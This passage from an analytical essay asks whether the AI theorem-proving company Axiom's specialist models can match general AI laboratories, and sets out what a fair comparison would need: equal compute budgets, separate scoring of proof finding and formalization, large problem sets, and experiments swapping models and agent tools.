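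Axiom starts from open models, which it can download and keep. If it rented a rival's model over the internet, it would depend on the rival's prices and permission. But Axiom can only start from what other developers choose to give away, and the large laboratories keep their strongest models to themselves.

ZenML's description may also be out of date. It fits the prover of late 2025 and early 2026, but the "dozens of AI agents" that formalized the classification may be a different system. Besides proving, these agents read old papers, plan and check translations, and a general model would suit several of these jobs. Axiom could settle the matter by publishing which model did what. The classification would be strong evidence that a specialist can keep up if the agents mostly ran on Axiom's own models, but if they ran on a rival's, Axiom's contribution was to organize them, as Peng did for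 Anthropic with Prove2Me.

### What evidence would settle it

None of these cases compares a specialist with a general laboratory under the same conditions. A fair test would give both the same problems, which neither had chosen, with the same text, deadline and budget. It would score finding a proof separately from formalizing one, because a system may be much better at one than at the other. The 2025 Putnam nearly met the first requirement, since several systems tried the same 12 problems, but they had different amounts of time and computing power.

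Tests comparing Axiom with the large laboratories should use equal budgets, because a system that makes more attempts can look more capable than it is. A system with a 2% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Axiom, which has raised $264 million, can't match the largest laboratories' spending, so a test with no budget limit would be unfair to it. A test with equal budgets might show that Axiom produces more proofs per dollar, which would be an advantage even if it lost every test without a limit.

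Chaudhuri's report is the best model for comparing Axiom with the large laboratories, because it gives the number of problems tried as well as the number solved: 9 of 353 Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A comparison would also need a large set of problems. The success rate on the Erdős problems was below 3%, so if a rival solved 14 of the 353 instead of 9, the difference could easily be luck. Axiom has not published a comparable count for its research problems.

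The most informative experiment would be to run Axiom's agents and tools with a leading general model, and to run Axiom's models in a simple loop like the basic agent in Chaudhuri's study. If the general model did better than Axiom's models both with Axiom's tools and in the simple loop, Axiom's advantage would lie in its tools and staff, and it would have little reason to keep training models. If Axiom's models did better even in the simple loop, Hong would be right that training on formal proof teaches something that general training doesn't. AXLE is public, so an outside group could try part of this now, but only Axiom can supply its models.
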